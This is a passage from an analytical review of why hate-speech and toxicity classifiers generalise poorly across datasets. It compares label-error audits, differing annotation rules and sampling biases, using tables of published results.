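The usual way to look for wrong labels is to read the examples a classifier got wrong. van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) did this early on in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*. They trained an ensemble of several kinds of classifier on Davidson's tweets and on 223,549 Wikipedia comments, studied the remaining errors, and named inconsistent labels as one of the main unsolved problems. But deciding that a label is inconsistent requires a rule, and Jigsaw, which released the Wikipedia comments, had published no official definitions for its six labels. It had said only that a toxic comment is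 a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

Recent audits have reported very different error rates. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, reviewers found problems with 56% of the HateXplain labels they re-read. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts the error rate in its HateXplain sample at 48.7%. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports two checks of labels on reader comments from German newspapers. In a sample of 91 comments, all four checkers rejected only five labels (5.5%), but in a second check of 313 comments from the same test set, the checkers overturned 64% of the labels.

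| Audit | Comments checked | Checkers | Rule applied | Labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aligning Attention* | 597 HateXplain posts that a classifier seemed to get wrong | two language-technology researchers with a background in hate speech | their own reading of HateXplain's labels | 335 (56%) |
| Xiao and colleagues | 76 HateXplain tweets on which the original annotators had disagreed | three members of the team | the United Nations definition, plus other posts by the same user | 37 (48.7%) |
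| Weber and colleagues, first check | 91 German comments | four people who had worked on the dataset | the dataset's own guidelines | 5 (5.5%) by all four |
| Weber and colleagues, second check | 313 German comments whose label GPT-4o contradicted | three people, working blind | the dataset's own guidelines | 201 (64%) by majority |

### Why the rates differ so much

Most of the difference comes from which comments were checked. Wrong labels are much more common among a classifier's apparent errors than in the dataset as a whole. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and a classifier is right about 80% of comments whether or not their label is wrong. It will contradict the label on 8% of all comments because the label is wrong, and on 18% because the classifier is wrong. Someone who checks only these contradictions will find that 31% of the labels are wrong, about three times the true rate.

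The HateXplain audit shows the same effect. The 597 re-read posts were the classifier's errors on a test set of 1,922, so the 335 problems found among them amount to 17% of the test set, and the 1,325 posts that nobody re-read may contain more wrong labels. When the researchers removed the 335 posts, the classifier's macro-F1 rose from 0.682 to 0.796. This is weak evidence of bad labels, because removing a classifier's errors raises its score whether or not the labels were wrong. Removing 335 of the 597 errors at random would have raised accuracy from 69% to 83%.

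Xiao and colleagues chose even harder comments. They started from 350 tweets on which HateXplain's three annotators had not agreed, and used the 76 that were still online. The original labels on these tweets usually rest on a vote of two to one. The checkers changed 48.7% of them, about as many as they would have changed by tossing a coin between the two disputed labels. With only 76 tweets, the true rate for such disputed tweets could lie between about 37% and 60%. The result shows that disputed labels are unstable, but it can't be extended to labels on which all the annotators agreed.

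Xiao and colleagues applied the United Nations definition of hate speech instead of HateXplain's own rules, so they did not strictly measure label noise. The UN definition excludes remarks about states, public officials and religious leaders. The team also treated a slur differently if the person using it belonged to the group it insults, which they checked by looking at that person's other posts. HateXplain's annotators saw only the post being labeled. Many of the 37 "errors" may therefore be correct under HateXplain's rules.

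The team's tests with language models also support this view. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, matched the original labels on 46% of the 76 tweets and the new ones on 66%. When the team withheld the user's other posts, it still matched the new labels on 63%, only two tweets fewer. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the definition, which the team had also put in GPT-4o's instructions. Even with that definition, the three checkers reached an alpha of only 0.52 before they settled their differences by discussion.

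Weber and colleagues came closest to measuring label noise, because their checkers knew the dataset's guidelines and applied them. They objected, for example, to the label "not hate speech" on a comment that urged readers to catch "the pig" and do as people in Bolivia had done. In their first check, the error rate depended heavily on how many checkers had to object. All four agreed that five of the 91 labels (5.5%) were wrong, but each checker alone disagreed with between 16 and 26 of them (18% to 29%). The four agreed with one another on only 51 comments. Each also marked between 18 and 45 comments as impossible to judge properly without more context, which is a reason to doubt that every comment has a right label.

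Weber and colleagues projected from five wrong labels in a sample of 91 that 78 to 96 of the 1,592 comments in the test set were mislabelled. That range is far too narrow for such a small sample. A standard 95% interval runs from about 2% to 12%, or roughly 40 to 195 comments. Their second check gives a firmer figure. They had GPT-4o classify the whole test set three times, with the guidelines in its instructions, and took its most frequent answer. It contradicted 314 labels, and three people independently relabelled those comments (one comment later dropped out for lack of an annotation). All three agreed with GPT-4o on 107 comments, or 6.7% of the test set. This is close to the 5.5% from the first check, although GPT-4o would have missed any errors that it shared with the annotators. If a two-to-one vote is enough, the count rises to 201 comments, or 12.6%.

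The HateXplain reviewers knew that they were reading apparent misclassifications, which may have made them readier to excuse the classifier. They overturned 56% of the labels they checked. The German checkers didn't know the classifier's answers and overturned 64%, so a high rate is possible without that knowledge. We can't tell from these two audits how much the knowledge affects the rate, because they differ in language, guidelines and classifier.

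### What the wrong labels have in common

In the German comments, the checkers changed 137 labels from "not hate" to "hate" and 64 from "hate" to "not hate", so the original annotators had missed hate more often than they had labeled harmless comments as hate. But a "hate" label was more likely to be wrong than a "not hate" label, because the dataset contains far more harmless comments. The checkers overturned 19% of the 329 "hate" labels and 11% of the 1,263 "not hate" labels.

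The reviewers described three patterns in HateXplain. Some posts labeled "normal" insulted a group, some labeled "hate speech" had no clear target, and the line between "offensive" and "hate" shifted from post to post. Merging offensive and hateful posts into one class before testing transfer removes the third kind of error, but the other two remain. The researchers conceded that some of the 335 cases might be legitimate disagreements.

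Correcting labels can change scores a lot. After the German relabelling, GPT-4o's F1 with no examples in its prompt rose from 0.59 to 0.75. Weber and colleagues warned that this comparison favours GPT-4o, because they rechecked only labels that differed from its own, so changes could only help it. Two systems that played no part in choosing which comments to recheck also improved. OpenAI's Moderation API, which flags harmful text, went from 0.49 to 0.60. Google's Perspective API, which scores toxicity, went from 0.46 to 0.61 at the lowest of three thresholds. Some of these gains come from the larger share of hate in the corrected data (25% instead of 21%), which tends to raise F1. The rest is the best evidence for this view, because it shows that wrong test labels can make working classifiers look considerably worse than they are.

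### From wrong labels to a transfer gap

A gain of 11 to 15 points within one dataset would mean an equally large transfer gap only if the target had this many errors and the source had none, which is unlikely when similar teams label both in similar ways. The effect on accuracy is smaller. If 6.7% of the target's labels are wrong at random, a classifier that gets about 90% of comments right loses about five points. Both figures are far below the 0.35 gap from Waseem and Hovy's tweets to Davidson's, so if wrong labels caused that gap, the errors must follow a pattern.

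In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) studied how well programs that mark the toxic words in a comment transfer between datasets. They used HateXplain and SemEval, a set of news-site comments in which annotators had highlighted the toxic words. They sorted a sample of the programs' errors using the error types from van Aken and colleagues, and found the label doubtful in 40.9% of the sampled errors on HateXplain and 23.5% on SemEval, so many of the apparent mistakes could be the annotators' fault.

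But on HateXplain, BERT scored an F1 of 74.9 out of 100 when trained on that dataset and 42.7 when trained on SemEval. Random errors in HateXplain's highlights can't explain that 32-point difference, because they would have lowered the first score too. BERT trained on HateXplain may have gained points by learning its annotators' habits, including the bad ones. A ready-made list of abusive words that used neither team's highlights scored 47.4 on HateXplain, higher than BERT trained on SemEval. On SemEval, BERT trained on HateXplain scored 25.7, and another ready-made list scored 42.9. In both cases, training on the other team's highlights did worse than using none. Habits in the highlighting could produce this result, but so could the different instructions. SemEval's annotators had to extract the toxic words, while HateXplain's had to highlight whatever justified the label they had chosen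 for the whole post.

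## Second view: each dataset labels by its own rules

A rival to the bad-labels view is that annotators mostly follow their team's rules, and a classifier does worse on a new dataset because the new team had different rules. SemEval and HateXplain, for example, gave their annotators different instructions. If this view is right, most labels should be correct by their own dataset's guidelines, and classifiers should transfer well between datasets with similar rules.

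### What counts as hate in four datasets

The table compares four widely used definitions on three points that often decide a label.

| Dataset | Is a slur enough? | Whom the rules protect | Is offensive language a separate class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | yes, if sexist or racial | minorities; the labels cover racism and sexism | no |
| Davidson | no | no groups named | yes |
| HatEval | only if it expresses hatred of women or immigrants | women and immigrants | no; it counts as not hate |
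| HateXplain | not stated | a list of groups that includes men, white people, Christians and heterosexuals | yes |

These differences mean that the same comment can get different labels. A quoted rap lyric containing a sexist slur is hate speech under Waseem and Hovy's first criterion, but Davidson and colleagues gave quoted rap lyrics as an example of what their definition leaves out. An attack on gay people is hate in HateXplain but not in HatEval. A comment that calls white men worthless can be hate in HateXplain, but the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, a 2021 collection of 41,255 comments written to be hard for classifiers, explicitly excludes men and white people as targets. HASOC, a 2019 research contest, classed threats of violence as offensive instead of hateful and included political opinion among its protected characteristics.

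A label can follow its dataset's rules and still look wrong to an outsider. HatEval's organisers counted tweets as hate if they presented immigrants as a threat to national security or as competitors for government resources. Seemann, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *The problem of varying annotations to identify abusive language in social media* that every HatEval tweet with a hashtag calling for a wall on the US border is labelled "hate". Many readers would call some of those tweets political opinion, but the labels are close to what the organisers asked for.

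### Same name, different category

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the categories of six English datasets. They converted words into vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. They averaged the vectors for each message and then for each category, and measured how far apart the categories were. They also ran Google's Perspective API on all six datasets, and its performance varied with the category and the dataset. They concluded that teams define equivalent concepts differently, which makes most of the public datasets incompatible.

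The distances between categories don't show that different labeling rules caused them, because a category's average also depends on what its messages are about. HatEval's hateful tweets are about women and immigrants, so their average would differ from that of another dataset's hateful tweets about other groups, even if both datasets used the same definition.

A year later, the same researchers studied what predicts transfer in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models* (2021). The choice of classifier and the kind of category mattered most, and classifiers that did well on their own dataset tended to do better on others. Broad categories such as "toxic" and "offensive" transferred better than hate speech. This fits the rules explanation, because teams that disagree about which groups to protect may still agree about which words are rude. It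 also fits the simpler explanation that swear words are easy to detect in any dataset.

### How merging classes creates disagreement

Merging each dataset's classes into "hate" and "not hate" before a transfer test can create conflicts between datasets that the annotators never had.

Most tweets in Davidson's dataset are labeled offensive rather than hateful. Some researchers count the offensive tweets as positive and others do not, which can greatly change a classifier's score. Suppose a classifier flags every hateful or offensive tweet and nothing else. If both categories count as positive, its F1 is 1. If only hate speech counts, its recall is still 1, but its precision is 0.07 and its F1 is 0.13, because it flags 83.2% of all tweets and only 5.8% are hate speech. The score changes even though the tweets and the annotators' votes stay the same.

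Shubeli and colleagues compromised by counting as hate both the tweets that most workers had called hateful and the offensive tweets with at least one "hate" vote. The second group makes up 69.8% of their hate examples. They dropped the other offensive tweets, which left 8,904 of the original 24,802 tweets, and the share of hate in their test set rose to 52.6%.

Shubeli and colleagues merged HateXplain's classes differently from Davidson's. They dropped HateXplain posts that most annotators had called offensive, and counted as not hate any post without a majority, such as one with one vote each for hate, offensive and normal. A post with two "offensive" votes and one "hate" vote therefore counts as hate in their version of Davidson but is left out of their version of HateXplain. Even if the two groups of annotators had judged every comment alike, the classifiers would have learned different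 boundaries. The transfer from HateXplain to Davidson had the lowest AUC of the six in the study, at 0.612. Shubeli and colleagues did not repeat the test with a different merging rule, so we can't tell how much of the drop the rule caused.

They also asked LLaMA-3, a language model from Meta, to label comments from each dataset. Among its confident answers, 7.3% contradicted the labels in Davidson and 35.2% contradicted those in HateXplain. In 99% of the HateXplain conflicts, LLaMA-3 had labeled the post as hate and the annotators had not. Random label errors would not be so one-sided. LLaMA-3 may have applied a broader definition of hate than HateXplain's annotators did, although annotators who often missed hate would produce the same pattern.

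### Do annotators follow their own guidelines?

Seemann and colleagues studied five English and four German datasets of abusive language. They drew 500 comments at random from each, half of them labelled abusive, and checked the labels against that dataset's own guidelines where these existed. Each researcher read part of the sample, and the group discussed any labels the reader doubted. They found only a few contradictory labels in Davidson's dataset and gave no count. The table shows the other eight, with the original annotators' agreement where Seemann and colleagues reported a chance-corrected figure.

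| Dataset | Doubtful labels out of 500 | Original annotators' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HASOC, English | 125 (25%) | 0.36 |
| OLID, English | 68 (13.6%) | 0.83, on 21 tweets |
| TRAC-2020, English | 54 (10.8%) | 0.75 |
| GermEval 2021, German | 41 (8.2%) | not given |
| HatEval, English | 21 (4.2%) | not given |
| HASOC, German | 10 (2%) | 0.43 |
| GermEval 2019, German | 8 (1.6%) | 0.59 |
| GermEval 2018, German | 4 (0.8%) | 0.66 |

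Overall, they doubted 331 of 4,000 labels (8.3%), and more than a third of the doubted labels came from English HASOC. Some of the doubted labels are probably correct. For example, GermEval 2021's annotators labeled Facebook comments and also considered the posts people were replying to. The published dataset leaves those posts out, so a label that made sense in the conversation can look arbitrary.

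These low rates support the view that most labels follow the rules, but the German HASOC figures show a weakness in the method. Seemann and colleagues doubted only 2% of those labels, yet two original annotators working on the same comments had reached a kappa of 0.43. People who label independently can disagree often even when a later reader would accept either choice. The check therefore shows that most labels are defensible under the guidelines, but not that different people would choose the same label under them.

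### Do datasets with similar rules transfer better?

Seemann and colleagues tested this on GermEval, a series of German research contests. The 2018 and 2019 contests used the same guidelines for separating offensive tweets from others. The 2021 guidelines listed more features, including sarcasm, shouting and accusations of lying. They trained three simple word-counting classifiers on one contest's data, tested them on another's, and compared the results with those of classifiers trained on the target contest's own data.

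Classifiers trained on 2018 data instead of 2019 data did about equally well on the 2019 test set, with average macro-F1 0.19% higher, but lost 3.23% on the 2021 test set. Classifiers trained on 2021 data lost 8.22% on the 2018 test set and 5.23% on the 2019 one. Seemann and colleagues concluded that even small differences between datasets harm transfer. But the platform and the annotators' access to context changed along with the guidelines. They also report that most of the 2019 training data came from the 2018 collection, so easy transfer between those two years is little evidence about the effect of the rules.

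Yuan and Rizoiu (2022), in *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, built a classifier that allows each dataset its own labeling rules. A single BERT model turns each comment into a list of numbers, and each dataset has a small output network, or "head", that turns those numbers into that dataset's labels. Training adjusts the shared BERT model using the errors from every head. One head can learn to separate offensive from hateful tweets, as Davidson's team did, while another learns Waseem and Hovy's labels, which don't make that distinction.

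They used nine datasets, including 20,327 tweets by American public figures that they had paid crowd workers to label. They trained on eight and tested on the ninth, repeating this for each dataset. Because a new dataset has no head, they froze the shared BERT model and trained a new head on all eight datasets, with the classes merged into "harmful" and "harmless". The table compares the macro-F1 of this system with that of the best BERT model trained on a single other dataset.

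| Target dataset | Best single source | Score from that source | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | Reddit | 0.808 | 0.874 |
| Reddit | Gab | 0.838 | 0.846 |
| Stormfront | Gab | 0.565 | 0.683 |
| Davidson | public figures | 0.635 | 0.682 |
| HatEval | public figures | 0.586 | 0.645 |
| Public figures | Stormfront | 0.566 | 0.618 |
| Fox News comments | Stormfront | 0.574 | 0.615 |
| HASOC, English | public figures | 0.596 | 0.531 |
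| Waseem and Hovy | public figures | 0.605 | 0.380 |

One team created both the Gab and Reddit datasets, using the same list of hateful keywords and three crowd workers for each item. Models trained on one scored above 0.80 on the other, while none of the remaining 70 pairings scored above 0.68. Yuan and Rizoiu took this as a sign that a team's definition of hate shapes its dataset. However, they also found that the two datasets use similar vocabulary, so either a shared definition or similar text could explain the result. The close match between Gab and Reddit also makes the shared model's best scores less impressive. When the model was tested on Reddit, its training data still included Gab, and the other seven datasets raised the score by only 0.008.

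The shared model beat the best single-source model on seven of the nine target datasets. On unseen datasets, though, Yuan and Rizoiu compared it only with models trained on one or two datasets, so the gains may come from more training data rather than from the separate heads. The system also scored lower on HatEval when HatEval was left out of its training data (0.645, compared with 0.753 when it was included).

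On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the score of 0.380 is lower than the 0.405 that labelling every tweet harmless would score, although another table in the paper gives 0.50 for the same test. Yuan and Rizoiu blamed the dataset's very specific labelling and also said it contained many false positives. The first reason concerns labelling rules and the second concerns noise, and their experiment can't separate the two.

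### Does a classifier learn the written definition?

In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) checked whether models trained on six datasets behave as the datasets' definitions imply. They first broke each definition into parts, including which groups it protects, whether dominant groups such as men and white people can be targets, how a comment must refer to the group, and whether it must encourage hatred, discrimination or violence.

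They then marked which of these parts each comment in HateCheck involved, so that they could change the correct answers to suit each definition. HateCheck is a set of 2,968 short test comments that are plainly hateful or plainly not. They also added comments about men and white people, as well as insults and swearing that target no group. They expected a model to get at least 80% right on anything its dataset's definition covered, because the comments are so simple.

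Most models did not fully follow the rules of the datasets they were trained on. The one trained on HateXplain missed most of the hateful comments, even about groups on HateXplain's list. Davidson's definition includes hatred, insults to a group and incitement to violence, but the model trained on Davidson's tweets did well only on violence. The model trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets correctly ignored attacks on groups their rules don't cover, but classed most of the racist comments as sexist. The model trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset did best, though it flagged attacks on white people, which that dataset's rules exclude.

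Khurana and colleagues found two reasons in the training data why a model can fail to learn the written rules. Relevant examples can be scarce, and annotators can break the rules. In Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the word "black" appears in only 64 examples, 11 of them labelled "racist", so the model had little to learn from. Annotators also labelled a tweet saying that women must be obedient as "racist", which is a plain mistake. In Measuring Hate Speech, a corpus whose definition protects men, one comment calling men trash counted as hate while two similar ones did not.

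They also tested each model on the other datasets, and found that models did not transfer better between datasets with similar definitions. This is evidence against the second view, but they measured only the share of the target's hateful comments that a model flagged. This measure doesn't count false alarms, such as those a model with a broad definition would raise on a dataset with a narrow one, so a model that flags everything gets a perfect score. The model trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset, where 54% of the examples are hate, scored highest, with 0.95 on HateXplain and 0.90 on Davidson.

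### Replacing one label with ten questions

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, separated reading a comment from applying a rule to it. They had a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each comment, such as whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur, calls for exclusion or only quotes someone else's hate. The model answered each question separately and was not asked whether the comment was hate speech. A decision tree, a short series of if-then steps, then learned from one dataset's labels how to classify a comment from its ten answers.

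The language model processes a comment the same way whatever the dataset, so only the tree changes with the training labels. The results are therefore useful for measuring how labeling rules differ between datasets. The table shows the AUC for trees trained on one dataset and tested on another, using Mistral 24B, the language model that did best overall. No tree was trained on ETHOS, a small set of social media comments, or on HateCheck.

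| Tree trained on | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | Stormfront | ETHOS | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.842 | 0.811 | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.945 |
| HateXplain | 0.821 | 0.830 | 0.923 | 0.914 | 0.947 |
| Stormfront | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.934 | 0.910 | 0.976 |

Judging a dataset with a tree from another one lowers the AUC by 0.01 to 0.07, and the three trees do almost equally well on ETHOS. The three teams therefore seem to have applied fairly similar rules, at least as far as these ten questions can show. The effect is smaller than we would expect under the second view, but the test could easily miss some differences in the rules. AUC ignores thresholds, so it doesn't change if two teams rank comments alike but draw the line between "offensive" and "hate" in different places. The ten questions also can't capture a rule such as HatEval's, which covers only hate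 against women and immigrants. Girón and colleagues did not test HatEval, Davidson or Waseem and Hovy, whose definitions differ most.

Girón and colleagues report that the checklist is more robust than fine-tuning, in which a language model trains directly on a dataset's labels. The checklist usually keeps a larger share of its original AUC on new datasets, partly because its original AUC is lower. But fine-tuning had the higher average AUC on new datasets in 16 of 24 comparisons, including all eight that used Measuring Hate Speech as training data. The checklist did better in five of the eight that used HateXplain. Its largest advantage there was with Mistral 24B. The fine-tuned model's AUC fell from 0.924 on HateXplain to an average of 0.658 on other datasets, while the checklist averaged 0.901.

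### When the rules are vague

One objection to this view is that many datasets have few labeling rules. Khurana and colleagues found published annotation guidelines for only one of their six datasets and relied on short definitions for the others. For HateXplain, they had little more than the list of target groups. Annotators for TRAC-2020, a set of YouTube comments, received no strict guidelines and were encouraged to discuss their views instead.

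When a dataset's rules don't cover a case, no label can break them, so none can count as noise. If a definition doesn't mention slurs, one annotator may treat every slur as hate and another may not, and neither has made a mistake. Each is relying on personal opinion. If most of a team's annotators happen to share an opinion, a classifier will learn it as if it were a written rule. This may be why Khurana and colleagues learned so little about transfer from comparing the written definitions.

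Even explicit rules don't guarantee consistent labels. Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments have one label for toxic comments and others for particular kinds of toxicity, so by the dataset's own scheme, any comment with a specific label should also be labeled toxic. Fortuna and colleagues found 317 obscene comments, 301 insults, 54 cases of identity hate and 22 threats without the "toxic" label. These make up at most about 4% of the comments with any negative label.

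HASOC is the clearest case of the same rules producing labels of different quality. Its organisers used one set of short definitions for English and German, but Seemann and colleagues doubted 25% of the English labels and only 2% of the German ones. In English, they often found the same insult labelled as offensive in one tweet and harmless in another. Both languages shared the same guidelines, so the difference must come from the annotators, the comments or the people who did the checking.

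## Third view: the comments differ more than the labels do

Even if every annotator on every team applied the same rules without a mistake, a classifier could still do badly on a new dataset, because it learns only from the comments its team collected. People who hold this view blame sampling. Keyword searches and prolific users fill the datasets with a few topics and authors, and the classifier learns to recognise those topics and authors.

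Suppose a team searches Twitter for the word "announcer" while many football fans are complaining about a female commentator, and 80 of the 100 tweets it finds are sexist. The team labels all 100 correctly. A classifier trained on these tweets learns that "announcer" is strong evidence of hate. This works well on the team's test set because those tweets came from the same search. On Twitter as a whole, perhaps one tweet in 100 with that word is sexist, and the classifier wrongly flags many of the others. The divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' limit covers this kind of loss of accuracy.

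### Words that give away the topic

In *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019), Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer looked for this effect in six datasets, merging each one's classes into abusive and not abusive. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word appears in abusive posts than it would if the word and the label were unrelated. In the Founta dataset, the top ten are all insults, slurs and swear words. In Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the top four are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because many of the tweets are about women commentating on sport.

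They then trained FastText, a word-based classifier, on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, though the team read them and found at most 5% abusive. Deleting 25 topic words, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, lowered the classifier's macro-F1 on its own dataset from 80.5 to 74.7 out of 100. The team picked these words from only the top 100, so the full effect of topic is probably larger.

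They also tested FastText across datasets. The table shows macro-F1 for four of the six datasets. The diagonal cells show each dataset's score on its own held-out posts.

| Trained on | Wikipedia | Founta | Waseem and Hovy | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 88.2 | 85.8 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta | 84.7 | 87.3 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 61.2 | 60.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |
| Facebook | 69.3 | 65.9 | 59.2 | 70.4 |

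The transfer gap between Wikipedia and Founta is under three points, although the two datasets come from different platforms and teams. The gap from Waseem and Hovy to the other three datasets is 19 to 25 points. Wiegand and colleagues attribute this to sampling. The Wikipedia and Founta teams started from random samples and then added posts likely to be abusive, while Waseem and Hovy searched for chosen terms and the Facebook team chose pages on heated topics. But about three quarters of the abusive posts in Wikipedia and Founta also contain a word from a list of abusive words, compared with 44% in Waseem and Hovy and 33% in the Facebook set. These words may therefore explain the good transfer as much as the sampling does.

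Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, objected that the six datasets differ in more than their sampling. They drew samples of 20,000 comments from each of two large collections, one from Wikipedia and one from news articles, either at random or by searching for heated topics such as immigration and feminism. On Wikipedia, a classifier's F1 on abusive comments was 65.6 for the random samples and 52.0 for the topic samples. On the news comments, the scores were 33.7 and 28.9. Switching collections changed the score much more than switching the sampling method, and they concluded that the source of the text can matter more. However, they trained and tested only within each sample, so their results measure how hard each sample is to classify, not how well a classifier trained on it transfers to others. The two collections also used different labelling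 schemes, which could explain part of the difference in scores.

### A handful of authors

Prolific users cause a similar problem. In the copy of Waseem and Hovy's data that Arango and colleagues recovered, two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets. One wrote over 40% of the sexist tweets and the other more than 90% of the racist ones. A classifier that recognised only these two users' writing would label nearly nine in ten tweets correctly.

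Arango and colleagues tested this by splitting the data so that no user had tweets in both the training set and the test set. The two systems they had already corrected for leaks then found only 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets. Before this split, the same systems had found 48% and 77% of the sexist tweets and 64% and 81% of the racist ones. Macro-F1 fell from 73 and 80 to 43.9 and 34.9, though the earlier scores were for three classes and the later ones for two.

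This is strong evidence for the third view, because the dataset, the labelling rules and the annotators all stayed the same. But it doesn't fully rule out the labels as a cause. If Waseem and Hovy judged a notorious account's tweets more harshly than other people's, a classifier would have scored higher by learning to do the same, and would have lost that advantage once the account was missing from the test set.

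The team also tried to fix the problem by keeping at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset. On HatEval, the two systems' F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 53 and 62, with half as much training data. But they also flagged 58% and 68% of the harmless tweets, up from 4% and 7%, and macro-F1 rose only from about 47 to 52 and 54. Much of the improvement on hateful tweets therefore came from flagging more tweets of both kinds, probably in part because hateful tweets made up 42% of the new training set, up from 32%.

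### Harmless comments have topics too

A classifier also learns what harmless comments look like, and these vary by platform. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, studied about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They sorted the comments into 20 topics using a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together. Eleven topics were about running Wikipedia, such as editing, sources and deletions. Comments on these topics made up 54% of all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

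They trained BERT on the Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets from Founta and from Waseem and Hovy. When they trained it only on comments from the eleven Wikipedia topics, it flagged many ordinary tweets as toxic, apparently because the tweets did not look like talk about editing. They then removed only the harmless comments on those topics from the full training set. The table shows the share of tweets that BERT classified correctly.

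| Test tweets | Trained on all comments | Trained without harmless Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|
| Founta, abusive | 94% | 96% |
| Founta, hateful | 62% | 67% |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexist | 26% | 30% |
| Waseem and Hovy, racist | 35% | 40% |
| Founta, normal | 96% | 97% |

Every row improved, which is unusual because changing the balance of classes normally improves one class at the expense of another. But the gains are small. BERT still missed 70% of the sexist tweets after the change, so Wikipedia's peculiar topics explain little of that failure. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko pointed to two other causes: the Wikipedia "toxic" label is broad, which is a rule difference, and the dataset has few examples of abuse aimed at particular groups, which is a text difference.

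The problem didn't show in the overall score. Macro-F1 on the tweets was about 0.9, as high as on Wikipedia, because Founta's abusive tweets made up nearly three quarters of the positive examples and BERT found almost all of them.

### From one target group to another

Hate against different groups uses different words. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested how much this affects classifiers. They took comments from four datasets that record which group each hateful comment attacks, and built a separate collection for each of ten groups. They drew equal amounts of hate from all four datasets for each collection, so that one team's labelling habits could not dominate. They then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each collection and tested it on the others. The table shows F1 on hateful comments for five of the ten groups.

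| Trained on hate against | Black people | Jews | LGBTQ+ people | Muslims and Arabs | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 78.2 | 32.7 | 23.9 | 28.4 | 28.6 |
| Jews | 21.2 | 79.9 | 17.7 | 25.5 | 14.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 22.2 | 20.3 | 72.4 | 15.2 | 29.1 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 38.6 | 57.3 | 28.0 | 77.0 | 30.1 |
| Women | 48.5 | 45.0 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 70.1 |

Hate makes up about 30% of each collection, so a classifier that flagged every comment would score about 46. Of the 20 transfers in the table, 17 score lower, probably because the classifiers missed most of the hate against groups they had not trained on. The typical words differ by group, which would explain the misses. Hateful comments about Jews often mention ovens and gas, those about Muslims mention bombs and terrorists, and those about LGBTQ+ people mention bathrooms.

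Transfer was better between some broader categories. Training on hate about race or ethnicity gave an F1 of 73.7 on hate about religion, close to the 78.5 from training on religion, but only 41.8 on hate about gender and sexuality. Yoder and colleagues suggested that people who post hate often blur race and religion, for example by treating Muslims and Arabs as one group. They also removed hate against dominant groups, such as men and white people, from seven datasets. Scores rose significantly in two, but removing hate against other groups of similar size also raised scores in two. So a classifier's performance may depend less on whether the labeling rules protect dominant groups than on which groups the examples attack.

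One study suggests otherwise. *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* describes a set of 100,000 English tweets that one team labelled, with equal numbers from five areas of hate. Classifiers trained on the other areas recovered 96% of the performance on a target area. A change of topic may therefore reduce performance only slightly when one team collects and labels every topic in the same way. Yoder and colleagues did mix their sources evenly, but they separated the comments by the group attacked, which is a finer division than broad areas.

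In *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) compared general datasets, which cover hate of any kind (Davidson and Founta), with datasets on particular topics (Waseem and Hovy, HatEval, and the datasets from two misogyny-detection contests). They kept only the hateful and normal tweets from Davidson and Founta, so they didn't have to decide how to count tweets that were merely offensive. The table shows macro-F1 for Google's T5 language model after training on each dataset alone, on the two general datasets together, or on all the topic datasets together.

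| Test set | Its own training set | General datasets | Topic datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 92.7 | 93.9 | 68.3 |
| Founta | 81.1 | 81.4 | 62.1 |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 85.8 | 52.2 | 87.9 |
| Waseem and Hovy, racism | 87.0 | 73.7 | 85.4 |
| HatEval, women | 46.3 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| HatEval, immigrants | 38.7 | 51.0 | 44.3 |

Outside HatEval, T5 lost 13 to 34 points when it trained only on the other type of dataset. Differences in labelling rules could cause some of this loss, but they can't explain why T5 scored only 46.5 when it trained on all the sexism and misogyny data and was then tested on detecting racism in Waseem and Hovy's tweets. That is about what it would score by labelling every tweet normal, even though the same two researchers had labelled both the sexist and the racist tweets using the same eleven criteria.

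Two datasets with the same topic heading can also differ greatly. Bourgeade and colleagues trained one version of T5 on the racist tweets from Waseem and Hovy and another on HatEval's tweets about immigrants, then tested both on tweets that express hate indirectly, without obvious slurs. The version trained on HatEval found 67% of the hate against immigrants and 52% of the hate against Black people. The version trained on Waseem and Hovy found only 1% and 2%, but it found 40% of the hate against Muslims. The account that posted most of Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets had a name that insulted Islam. These percentages don't show how many harmless tweets each version would flag.

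### HatEval's training and test sets

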